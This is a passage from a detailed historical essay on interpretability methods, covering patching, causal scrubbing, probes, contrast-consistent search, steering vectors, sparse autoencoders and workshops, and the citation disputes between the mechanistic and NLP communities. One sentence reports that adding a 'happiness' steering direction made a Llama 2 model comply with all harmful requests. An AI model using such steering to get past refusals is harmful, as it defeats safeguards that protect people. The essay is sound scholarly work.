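The same reader later qualified this. Newer papers from Geiger's group did make several swaps at once, which brought the methods closer together. But the reader had underestimated how much it matters that causal scrubbing gives each later component its own copy, which makes it stricter in some cases. In other cases it is more lenient. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, causal scrubbing permits no swaps, so the hypothesis passes without being tested.

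In a retrospective comment, one of the developers of causal scrubbing wrote that its core contribution was to score a whole explanation with a single number. That number is an average, and *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post from March 2023, gives examples where it is misleading. A wrong hypothesis can make the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and if these effects cancel out, the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

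### Attribution patching

Activation patching is slow because each component needs its own run. Testing every head of GPT-2 Small at every position in a 15-token sentence takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes, one on each of the sentences being compared, and one backward pass to compute gradients.

Let *s*(*h*) be the model's score as a function of one activation *h*, with everything before it held fixed. Patching changes the activation from *h* to *h*′. If the change is small, a straight line approximates the curve:

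*s*(*h*′) − *s*(*h*) ≈ (*h*′ − *h*) × d*s*/d*h*

The left side is the true effect of the patch. The right side is the change in the activation times the gradient, which says how quickly the score changes as the activation starts to move. Suppose the activation is 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.8 in the clean run, and the gradient in the corrupted run is 4.5. The estimate is 0.6 × 4.5 = 2.7. If the patch really raises the score from −1 to 2, the true effect is 3, so the estimate is 10% too low. It gives the component credit for 67.5% of the gap instead of 75%. (For a whole list of activations, the researcher does the multiplication for each one and adds up the products.)

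The estimate can be much worse when the curve bends sharply. Some neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect, even if the real patch would switch the neuron on.

Attribution patching is very close to a saliency calculation. Applying its formula to pixels, with a blank image as the second run, would give a plain saliency map multiplied by the image, apart from a minus sign. That product is a common saliency method. Attribution patching differs in that it uses activations inside the network and a more informative second run.

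Integrated gradients, another saliency method, can remove the error altogether by averaging the gradient along the path from the old value to the new one. If the gradient averages 5 between 0.2 and 0.8, the effect is exactly 0.6 × 5 = 3. Geiger's group notes in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* that integrated gradients can compute interchange interventions. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues had criticised the method for giving each representation only a single number. Both points are sound, because the number can be correct without revealing what the representation means.

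Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Nanda (2023) and Kramár et al. (2024) as signs that the mechanistic community had given up its original aim of distinguishing itself from saliency. Olah objected that saliency maps don't show what algorithm the model ran, and this applies equally to a chart of attribution patching or activation patching scores. Wang and colleagues got from such charts to an algorithm by examining what each head attended to and what it wrote, and by running further experiments.

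So attribution patching puts an old approximation to a new use. This is valuable because researchers can search large models quickly, then check the most promising components by actually patching them.

### Who cited whom

None of these methods is the clear case of reinvention that Casper's reader asked for. Activation patching came from NLP research, but the mechanistic community mostly adopted it openly. Causal scrubbing comes closest because it repeats a central idea of the Stanford work without mentioning it, but its developers say they knew the work and forgot to cite it.

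| Later work | Earlier work | Evidence of a connection | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Vig and colleagues | Cited as a general method for changing internal activations | Related: same swap, different test |
| Causal tracing (ROME) | Vig and colleagues | Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers | Same method, with noise as the corruption |
| Path patching | Vig and colleagues | Cited as the work that path patching "generalizes" | Related: an extension to single paths |
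| Path patching | Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Cited, though their 2020 paper is not | Related: similar swap, different aim |
| Causal scrubbing | Vig and colleagues | Not mentioned in the main post | Related: similar swap, different aim |
| Causal scrubbing | Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Not mentioned in the main post | Closely related, with a new testing procedure |

Path patching and causal scrubbing came from Redwood in 2022, and Buck Shlegeris worked on both. Chan and colleagues said that the study by Wang and colleagues had strongly inspired them. Wang and colleagues, who published at ICLR, cited Vig, Geiger and Meng, while the main forum post on causal scrubbing discussed only Meng's work. Two publications can't prove much about venues, but they suggest that the missing citations had more to do with the habits of forum writing than with ignorance of the literature.

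Wang and colleagues also took a broad view of their field. They opened by describing mechanistic interpretability and cited Geiger's 2021 paper and ROME as examples, whereas Nanda had left ROME out.

Nanda had also credited ROME with activation patching, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and Geiger had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. A newcomer who relied on Nanda's guide would have dated the method two years too late, even though the paper by Wang and colleagues cited the right source.

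Redwood's discovery of the Mary-and-John circuit has since been misattributed in a similar way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 that reproduces much of the circuit from memorized knowledge and attributes the discovery to Anthropic.

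## Were the representation methods new? Probes, steering vectors and sparse features

A researcher who has patched a model knows which activations matter for an answer but may not know what they represent. Researchers use probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders to find out. Academics had used some version of each before the mechanistic community adopted them, so if the community reinvented anything, the evidence should be in these methods.

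### What a probe's accuracy means

Zhang and Bowman's 2018 results on random networks raised doubts about how much of a probe's score comes from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

They started with part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe sees the activations for a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as "adjective" or "plural noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. If "cat" happened to draw "adverb", it counted as an adverb in every sentence. No network knows anything about these tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Then

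selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

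These probes were too close in accuracy on the real tags to choose between them. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned most of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the usual way of restraining probes at the time, didn't consistently help.

Selectivity can also change what a researcher concludes about the network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang argue that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and the probe uses this as a shortcut.

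Other NLP researchers soon objected to the details. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need controls but pointed out that real tags depend on context. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises each word's tag. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed instead to measure how many bits it would take to send the tags to someone who already has the activations, which counts the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

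These controls are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main layers beat their controls. Barez and colleagues also teach selectivity in their 2026 survey. Anyone who started probing language models in 2022 could have found the method in papers published two or three years earlier.

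### Contrast-consistent search

Casper's example of a paper that ignored this literature was Burns, Ye and colleagues' *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out what a model "knows", even when it outputs something false, without giving the probe any correct answers.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and turns it into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activations from the first and the average "No" activations from the second, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

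*L* = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term small by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If the probe gives 0.5 twice, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that reversed every true and false label could also reach a loss of zero, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both readings and kept the better score.

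Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. An ordinary probe trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. Putting absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's. This result is less impressive because correct answers at the start had a similar effect, so the model may have been confused rather than misled.

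A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, showed a more serious problem by proving that the loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe could ignore truth and check only whether the question mentions an animal. If it does, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No", and otherwise it does the reverse. This probe's loss is exactly zero. In practice, the method tends to find whatever distinction is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth.

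Casper had a point about the name, because the method trains a linear probe and people who follow the probing literature would have recognised "contrastive probing". But "consistent" does describe the new part, the loss. His objection to "unsupervised" is weaker. He preferred "self-supervised" because the method needs pairs of true and false statements, but the researchers create these pairs mechanically and never tell the probe which statement is true.

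He was right about the citations. The reference list contains no papers from the probing literature, even in the version of March 2024, more than a year after his post. Burns and colleagues do credit a 2016 study of gender bias in word embeddings for an idea similar to one of their variants. Unfamiliarity with the field doesn't fully explain the omission, because one of the four authors, Dan Klein, is a well-known NLP professor at Berkeley. Two later papers on the method, one by Farquhar and colleagues and the other *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), cite an early paper on linear probes by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio.

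The missing citations made the account of related work poor, but the paper did train an old kind of probe in a new way. Casper named an earlier paper that probed without supervision, though not one that used this loss.

### Three ways to get a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its output. Researchers have done arithmetic on representations since at least 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues solved some analogies by adding and subtracting word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Image researchers later made generated faces smile by adding a "smile" direction. Giulianelli's 2018 experiment changed a language model's activations to nudge it towards the right verbs.

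The name comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They asked whether one vector could make GPT-2 produce a chosen sentence while its weights stayed fixed. For a sentence with tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, they looked for the vector *z* that maximises

log *p*(*x*₁ | *z*) + log *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁, *z*) + … + log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *z*)

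The vector *z* started out random, and gradient descent improved it. When *z* was added in the middle layers, GPT-2 reproduced sentences almost perfectly.

They then used these vectors to change the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, averaged each group, and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding 1.5 times the result to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" gave "the desserts were very tasty". Making positive sentences negative was harder. At the same strength, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about a bitter taste.

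Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the gradient descent. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations *h*₊ and *h*₋ at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference while the model read a third prompt:

*h* → *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

After this change, GPT-2 XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer made the model mention weddings in over 90% of its outputs, compared with about 2% without the vector.

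Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used more examples. They put each one into a template to ask the model to consider, say, the amount of truthfulness in a statement. They recorded the activations at the last token, subtracted them in pairs, and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They took this direction's dot product with new activations to read the model, and also used the direction to steer it. Adding a "happiness" direction to a version of Llama 2 raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0% to 100%. Subtracting a direction for memorised text reduced the share of famous quotations that another version completed word for word from 89.3% to 47.6%, while its recall of historical dates fell by only a percentage point.

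| Method | How the researchers obtain the vector | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent, then a difference of averages for sentiment | A target sentence, or about 100 examples of each sentiment |
| Turner and colleagues | Difference between the activations on two prompts | One pair of prompts |
| Zou and colleagues | PCA on differences between paired activations | Usually 5 to 128 examples |

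Turner and colleagues are the clearest example of good practice in crediting earlier work. In the October 2024 version of their paper, they credit Subramani with the term "steering vector" in the abstract, describe an even earlier method from 2020, and include a table that shows where their own work fits. They also note that another group had independently developed a similar method. They accurately present their contribution as a way to get the vector with less computation.

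Zou and colleagues did worse at citing earlier work. The related-work section of their first version, from October 2023, discusses Turner's method but not Subramani's. It cites some recent work that trained classifiers on activations, including Burns's, and a paper by Ravfogel, who soon afterwards criticized other people's citations. But Belinkov's complaint holds up, because the section omits the literature on probes and their controls even though the researchers list linear probing as one way to carry out the last step of their own method. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a later survey, also gives the choice as a supervised linear probe or PCA.

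Zou and colleagues also describe a "termination" experiment, similar to lesion studies in neuroscience by their own comparison, in which a researcher removes some activity from the network and measures how much worse it performs. Yanai Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues had done something very similar to language models in 2021 under the name "amnesic probing", and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model used the property it detected. Zou's paper does not cite Elazar's.

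The closest precedent for the PCA step came from within the safety community. In a variant of their method, Burns and colleagues had computed the differences between activations for "Yes" and "No" statements and taken the top principal component. Zou and colleagues changed the template and the pairs, applied the calculation to many more concepts, and used the result to steer. They cite Burns's paper and compare their results with contrast-consistent search. Their reading method is best described as an extension of Burns's idea, and it was also preceded by an older literature that they mostly do not cite.

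### Whether representation engineering belongs in the charge

Zou and colleagues distinguish their work from mechanistic interpretability in a diagram and an appendix. They describe mechanistic researchers as working from the bottom up, starting with neurons and circuits, and describe their own approach as top-down, with whole patterns of activity as the basic unit. They also doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, partly because some networks keep working when researchers remove entire layers.

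Using this paper as evidence about circuit research would therefore be unfair. Its method is mechanistic in the broad technical sense because it studies activations. Some of the steering experiments also come close to the narrow technical sense, since they show that changing the activations changes the output, but they do not trace how. Only the narrow cultural sense matters for the complaint, though. Zou's first affiliation on the paper is the Center for AI Safety, so by Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule the paper counts as mechanistic interpretability in that sense, whatever its method is called.

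It also fits Casper's broader charge. Zou and colleagues wrote that the view of cognition behind their approach "currently has no analogue in machine learning". That is hard to defend, because NLP researchers had been studying patterns across many activations, without reducing them to circuits, since at least 2016. A reader who believed the claim would have had no reason to look for that earlier work.

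### Three concepts in two dimensions

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to choose a concept first. Sparse autoencoders are meant to discover the concepts from the activations, and the case for them depends on superposition.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but needs to represent three concepts: cats, chess and taxes. It can give each a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

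cats = (1, 0)

chess = (−0.5, 0.87)

taxes = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several concepts are present, their directions add up. One can read a concept back by taking the dot product of the sum with that concept's direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for cats | Reading for chess | Reading for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
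| Cats and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one concept is present. When two are present, the readings are too weak but still pick out the right concepts. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The scheme works well if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most things people write about. It also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since the first activation here responds to all three concepts.

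Sparse coding is a way of recovering such directions without knowing them in advance. Let *x* be the activations for one token. The researcher looks for a large set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, … of fixed length, shared by all tokens, and an amount *a*ₖ of each direction for every token, so as to minimise

‖*x* − Σₖ *a*ₖ *d*ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ |*a*ₖ|

The first part is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for every direction used, so most of the amounts end up at zero.

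For a text about cats and chess, using 1 of each direction rebuilds *x* exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. But *x* is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1, so a fourth direction for "cats and chess together" would rebuild it with a penalty of only λ. If the pair came up often enough, sparse coding would use the combined direction, even though the network in this example has no such concept. The directions that the method finds therefore depend on the data and the researcher's settings as well as on the network.

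A sparse autoencoder uses essentially the same objective. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each *x*, but a sparse autoencoder trains a small network to estimate the amounts in one step, which makes it practical to process billions of tokens.

### From word senses to sparse autoencoders

In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings. Each word had a single embedding, so the same vector had to represent "tie" as clothing and as a drawn match. They showed that the embedding is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per sense, which they called "superposition". Sparse coding recovered many of the senses using about 2,000 directions in total and at most five per word.

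SPINE, published by Anant Subramanian and colleagues in 2018, was already a sparse autoencoder for language. It turned standard word embeddings into longer vectors made up mostly of zeros, and people who inspected the results found the new dimensions much easier to interpret than the old ones. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the activations of the transformer BERT and found directions for individual word senses, sentence patterns and relationships across longer stretches of text. Yun's colleagues included Bruno Olshausen, who had helped develop sparse coding in the 1990s as a theory of vision.

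In the autumn of 2023, two groups combined these ideas. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of small language models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic did the same with a one-layer transformer. In their main experiment, they broke 512 neurons down into 4,096 features. They described many features in detail, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences, and checked that turning a feature up changed the model's output in the expected way.

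I would call the 2023 papers a substantial extension of known methods. The objective was decades old, and SPINE had already used an autoencoder. Yun's study came closest, and Cunningham and colleagues named it among the few earlier attempts to learn such directions from a trained model. The 2023 papers combined these methods, applied them to transformers at a larger scale, and used interventions to test the features.

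Saphra and Wiegreffe say that sparse encoding is a longstanding interest of the NLP community, which is a milder claim than saying it was reinvented. They cite seven papers, starting with SPINE. The list includes Nicola De Cao's work on finding a few neurons to intervene on, which is a different problem. It omits both Arora's and Yun's papers, which would have supported the claim better, so specialists evidently had trouble finding the right precedents too.

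### Superposition and entanglement

Casper treated "superposition" and "entanglement" as two names for one problem. A representation is entangled when things that vary independently in the world, such as an object's colour and its position, are mixed across the same neurons. Disentanglement researchers try to train networks that keep them apart.

Superposition is a specific explanation of the same mixing. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only colour and position, along two perpendicular diagonals. Both neurons respond to both properties, so the representation is entangled, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each property its own axis. No rotation can do this for cats, chess and taxes, because there are three concepts and only two axes. Separating them requires a space with more dimensions, which a sparse autoencoder provides.

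Entanglement is thus a good synonym for the symptom that the mechanistic community calls polysemanticity, when one neuron responds to several unrelated things, so Casper's complaint about that term is fair. The complaint doesn't work for superposition, and his own history of the word is evidence against it, since he traced the word to Arora's paper on language. He also mentioned a 1989 paper by Simon Thorpe on how a code can hold more concepts than it has dimensions, which is a better precedent for superposition than entanglement is.

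*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, also contributed more than a new name. In 2022 they trained very small networks to compress several made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. Because they had made the features themselves, they could control how often each appeared and see exactly where the network put it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always present represented only the two most important. When the features were rarer, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they were rarer still, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that others had proposed superposition before, but said they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network, and nobody in this debate has produced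 one. The demonstration covers only toy networks, and how closely large language models follow the same pattern is a separate question.

### Older baselines catch up

In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, including Geiger, released AxBench, a benchmark that compares these methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It tests whether a method can detect a given concept in a text, and whether it can steer the model towards the concept without ruining its answer. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that changed activations, and fine-tuning came next. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive in either test.

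Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results that March. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to one feature from a sparse autoencoder failed even on its training data. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also generalised worse than probes trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently lost useful information. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after this.

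Both studies tested concepts that the researchers had chosen beforehand, which suits probes. Nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, and the best reason to use a sparse autoencoder is to find such concepts. Still, many people had hoped that sparse features would also be better tools for monitoring and control, and a method from the previous decade outperformed them on these tests.

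### Would reading more have helped?

The probing literature could have helped most with evaluation. Its main lesson is that a plausible result needs a baseline, and the obvious baseline for a sparse autoencoder that detects harmful requests is a linear probe. Early papers on sparse autoencoders mostly compared them with other methods that need no labels, such as PCA, and tested whether people or language models could describe the features. That was reasonable for a method of discovery, but the comparison with probes, which proved so damaging, came late. Saphra and Wiegreffe had warned in 2024 that many old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders, including that researchers must show that the model uses what the method finds.

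The random-network test has a similar history. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that a common automatic measure rated their features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Zhang and Bowman's 2018 paper could have suggested the experiment, and the idea had not been lost by 2025, since Bricken and colleagues had tried a random transformer in 2023. They noticed that its features mostly responded to single tokens, a difference that the automatic measure was too crude to detect.

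It is harder to show that reading older work would have changed much for the other methods. Turner and colleagues had found the relevant work on steering. Burns and colleagues asked whether their probe was detecting truth and tested it on unrelated tasks, though they didn't cite the people who had raised such doubts before. Farquhar proved a flaw in their loss, but the loss was new and no older paper had discussed it.

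The earlier papers on sparse coding, Arora, SPINE and Yun, all reported success and contained little warning of the 2025 results. Someone who read all three in 2021 would have had good reason to start training sparse autoencoders two years sooner.

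## 2024 to 2026: The label is adopted and the communities begin to share work

Yonatan Belinkov complained in 2023 that safety researchers had ignored five years of earlier work. That December, Alessandro Stolfo, Belinkov and Mrinmaya Sachan published "A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis" at EMNLP. Belinkov had helped Vig and colleagues bring causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020, but the word "mechanistic" in the title came from the safety community.

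### Students, money and pizza

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the choice to adopt the label mainly to incentives: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Prospective doctoral students were excited about mechanistic interpretability in particular, so a professor who called the same research "probing" or "analysis" might not attract them. Effective altruist charities were funding mechanistic interpretability. The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities, where people discussed existential risk and interpretability over meals. NLP researchers also used the term to show that they were engaging with the mechanistic community's work.

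The evidence for this is thin. Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence about students is one quoted remark by Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech. For funding, they cite the grant lists of three funders, which show that grants existed but not that anyone changed their vocabulary to get one. They also cite the 2022 survey by Räuker, Casper and colleagues for the claim that the mechanistic community accounts for much of the field's growth, but most of that survey's material came from outside the safety community. A small community could still account for much of the growth, but a 2022 survey is weak evidence about what NLP professors were doing in 2024.

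Better evidence about funding came in 2025, when *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues) acknowledged partial support from Open Philanthropy, which had asked for mechanistic proposals in 2021. Safety money had therefore reached the NLP community's own workshop, for a project whose paper uses "mechanistic" in its first sentence.

NLP researchers may also have adopted the label because they agreed with the approach. Some of them changed what they studied, although they could have simply relabelled their probing studies if they had only wanted the name. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the circuits framework inspired work in the NLP community, such as a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita for tracing how information flows through a model. Belinkov later co-wrote papers on how to find circuits faithfully and how to build them from sparse autoencoder features.

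The two explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. A student who arrives because of the name brings the methods along, and a professor who already likes circuits has no reason to turn down a grant for them. The explanations would be easier to separate if the funding ended. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe thought that the alignment community might one day lose interest and withdraw some of its generous resources, and that other researchers would probably carry on.

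They also warned that embracing the term had "not fully unified" the communities. NLP researchers were still more likely to use linguistics and automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines. Mechanistic researchers were more likely to take up Anthropic's latest work, as they did with sparse autoencoders after 2023. The groups also still preferred different venues. A shared name can make this split harder to notice, whereas in 2022 a newcomer who read only mechanistic papers could see from the label that other kinds of interpretability research existed.

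### Workshops with the name in the title

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), the first of its kind at ICML, met in Vienna on 27 July. The organisers wrote that industry and academia seemed to be working in "relatively separate threads", each with slightly different notation and terminology, and they wanted to bring them together. Neel Nanda and Lawrence Chan came from the mechanistic community, and their co-organisers included Atticus Geiger and Mor Geva, an NLP researcher at Tel Aviv University. Saphra was on the panel, a few months before *Mechanistic?* appeared.

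The call for papers listed the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, which Nanda's 2022 guide had omitted, first among work on patching, followed by Geiger's. It also included the question of where mechanistic methods beat linear probes or fine-tuning in a fair comparison. Sparse autoencoders did badly in such comparisons the next year. The call listed representation engineering among the "strong non-mechanistic baselines", which matches how Zou and colleagues described their own work. This means that the organisers were using "mechanistic" to describe a method, not a group of people.

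The organisers of the 2024 mechanistic interpretability workshop list 93 accepted papers. A year later, on the site of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, they reported more than 140 submissions for 2024. Together these figures imply that about two thirds were accepted. That isn't comparable to a conference's acceptance rate, because the workshop doesn't formally publish papers and lets authors submit work that is under review elsewhere. In 2026 the organisers also invited papers that the main ICML conference had already accepted, according to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's newsletter *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026). BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists 28 full papers for 2025, but these are formal publications, so that count isn't comparable to the workshop's 93.

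Over 600 people attended the NeurIPS meeting in December 2025, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the next edition, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. That is about as many as had signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018. Submissions grew faster than attendance. The 2026 edition in Seoul received about 800, more than five times as many as in 2024.

In June 2026, people in the field discussed whether interpretability should have its own conference. A one-day workshop has too little time for 800 papers, and because it doesn't formally publish them, researchers still have to find another venue. A conference could improve relations between the communities, since missing citations would be easier to catch if probing studies and circuit studies went to the same reviewers. But if it grew out of the mechanistic workshops, it would also give their regulars another reason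 not to submit to the ACL.

The regional meetings in New England mixed the communities more thoroughly. David Bau of Northeastern University and Max Tegmark of MIT were the senior organisers of the first, in August 2024. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024) invited submissions "on all aspects of interpretability", using the label in its broad cultural sense. A year later, NEMI (2025) listed Jacob Andreas, who had questioned what the label meant, on its senior programme committee. NEMI (2026) listed Saphra and Aaron Mueller on the committee. That meeting received over 100 submissions and had nearly 300 attendees, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026).

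Some of the contact between the communities came through NLP events. Gabriele Sarti, who later helped organise BlackboxNLP, ran a social gathering for mechanistic interpretability researchers with Nikhil Prakash at ICLR 2024. Two of the five oral presentations at a 2025 New England NLP meeting had "circuit" or "mechanistic" in their titles (New England NLP Meeting Series, *Accepted Work*).

As more people joined the community, the mechanistic interpretability workshops stopped enforcing a narrow definition of the term. In August 2025 the organisers of the NeurIPS workshop said they would take any paper that advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025)). This is the broad technical sense of the term, which would include a 2016 probing study.

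### Two joint papers with different authors

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set out what the field still had to solve. It came out as a preprint in January 2025 and in a peer-reviewed machine learning journal that September, and people often point to it as a joint statement. Six co-authors worked at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Harvard and Northeastern. Stephen Casper, who two years earlier had accused the community of not reading enough, was also a co-author.

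But most of these people belong to the mechanistic community or to general machine learning. Geiger has a link to the ACL world through an early paper on interchange interventions, published at BlackboxNLP in 2020, but Belinkov, Saphra and Wiegreffe are not on the list. The paper was more a collaboration between industry and academia than one between mechanistic and NLP researchers.

The other joint effort seems to have the opposite mix of authors. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing methods. Wiegreffe is the third of its 23 authors and Belinkov the last. One of the 23 was an independent researcher, and the rest worked at universities, the Allen Institute for AI or Geiger's small research group. None listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Apollo as an affiliation. Only Geiger and Bau are on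 both papers.

The benchmark paper does discuss the two literatures together. Mueller and colleagues explain that "activation patching", "resampling ablation" and "interchange intervention" can all mean giving a component the value it would have on another input. They cite Vig and Geiger alongside the Redwood post on causal scrubbing, which had left both out of its main text.

They also base half the benchmark on causal abstraction, the theory from Geiger's group. The theory suits this use because it does not specify what the parts of an explanation should be. A researcher can propose neurons, rotated directions or sparse autoencoder features, and the same test applies to all of them. Mueller and colleagues say that the right unit of analysis is still "hotly debated", and researchers can use the test without settling that debate.

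### How the benchmark scores a circuit

The benchmark's four main tasks are completing sentences about Mary and John, adding and subtracting numbers, answering simple multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Part of the test data is private, so nobody can tune a method to it.

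In one track, researchers submit circuits. To test a circuit *C*, the organisers replace everything outside it with activations from a different input and measure a score *m*, the logit difference between the answers that suit the two inputs. They compare this with the whole network *N* and with the empty circuit ∅, in which they have replaced everything:

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

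This has the same form as the patching formula. If the whole network scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 0, a circuit that scores 3 has *f* = 0.75. A circuit that scores 5 has *f* = 1.25, because it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer.

Whether 1.25 is better than 1 depends on what the researcher wants. Someone who is looking for the parts that make the model good at a task should be pleased. Someone who wants to explain what the model really does should not be, since the circuit no longer behaves like the model. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier studies often blurred these aims, so they defined two measures. If *k* is the share of the network's connections that the circuit may include, then

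CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

A good circuit has a high circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a circuit-model distance (CMD) close to zero. The organisers estimate both from about ten circuit sizes, starting at 0.1% of the connections. If *f* were 1.25 at every size, CPR would be 1.25 and CMD would be 0.25.

The best method overall combined attribution patching with integrated gradients. A version of it by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov had appeared at the 2024 mechanistic workshop.

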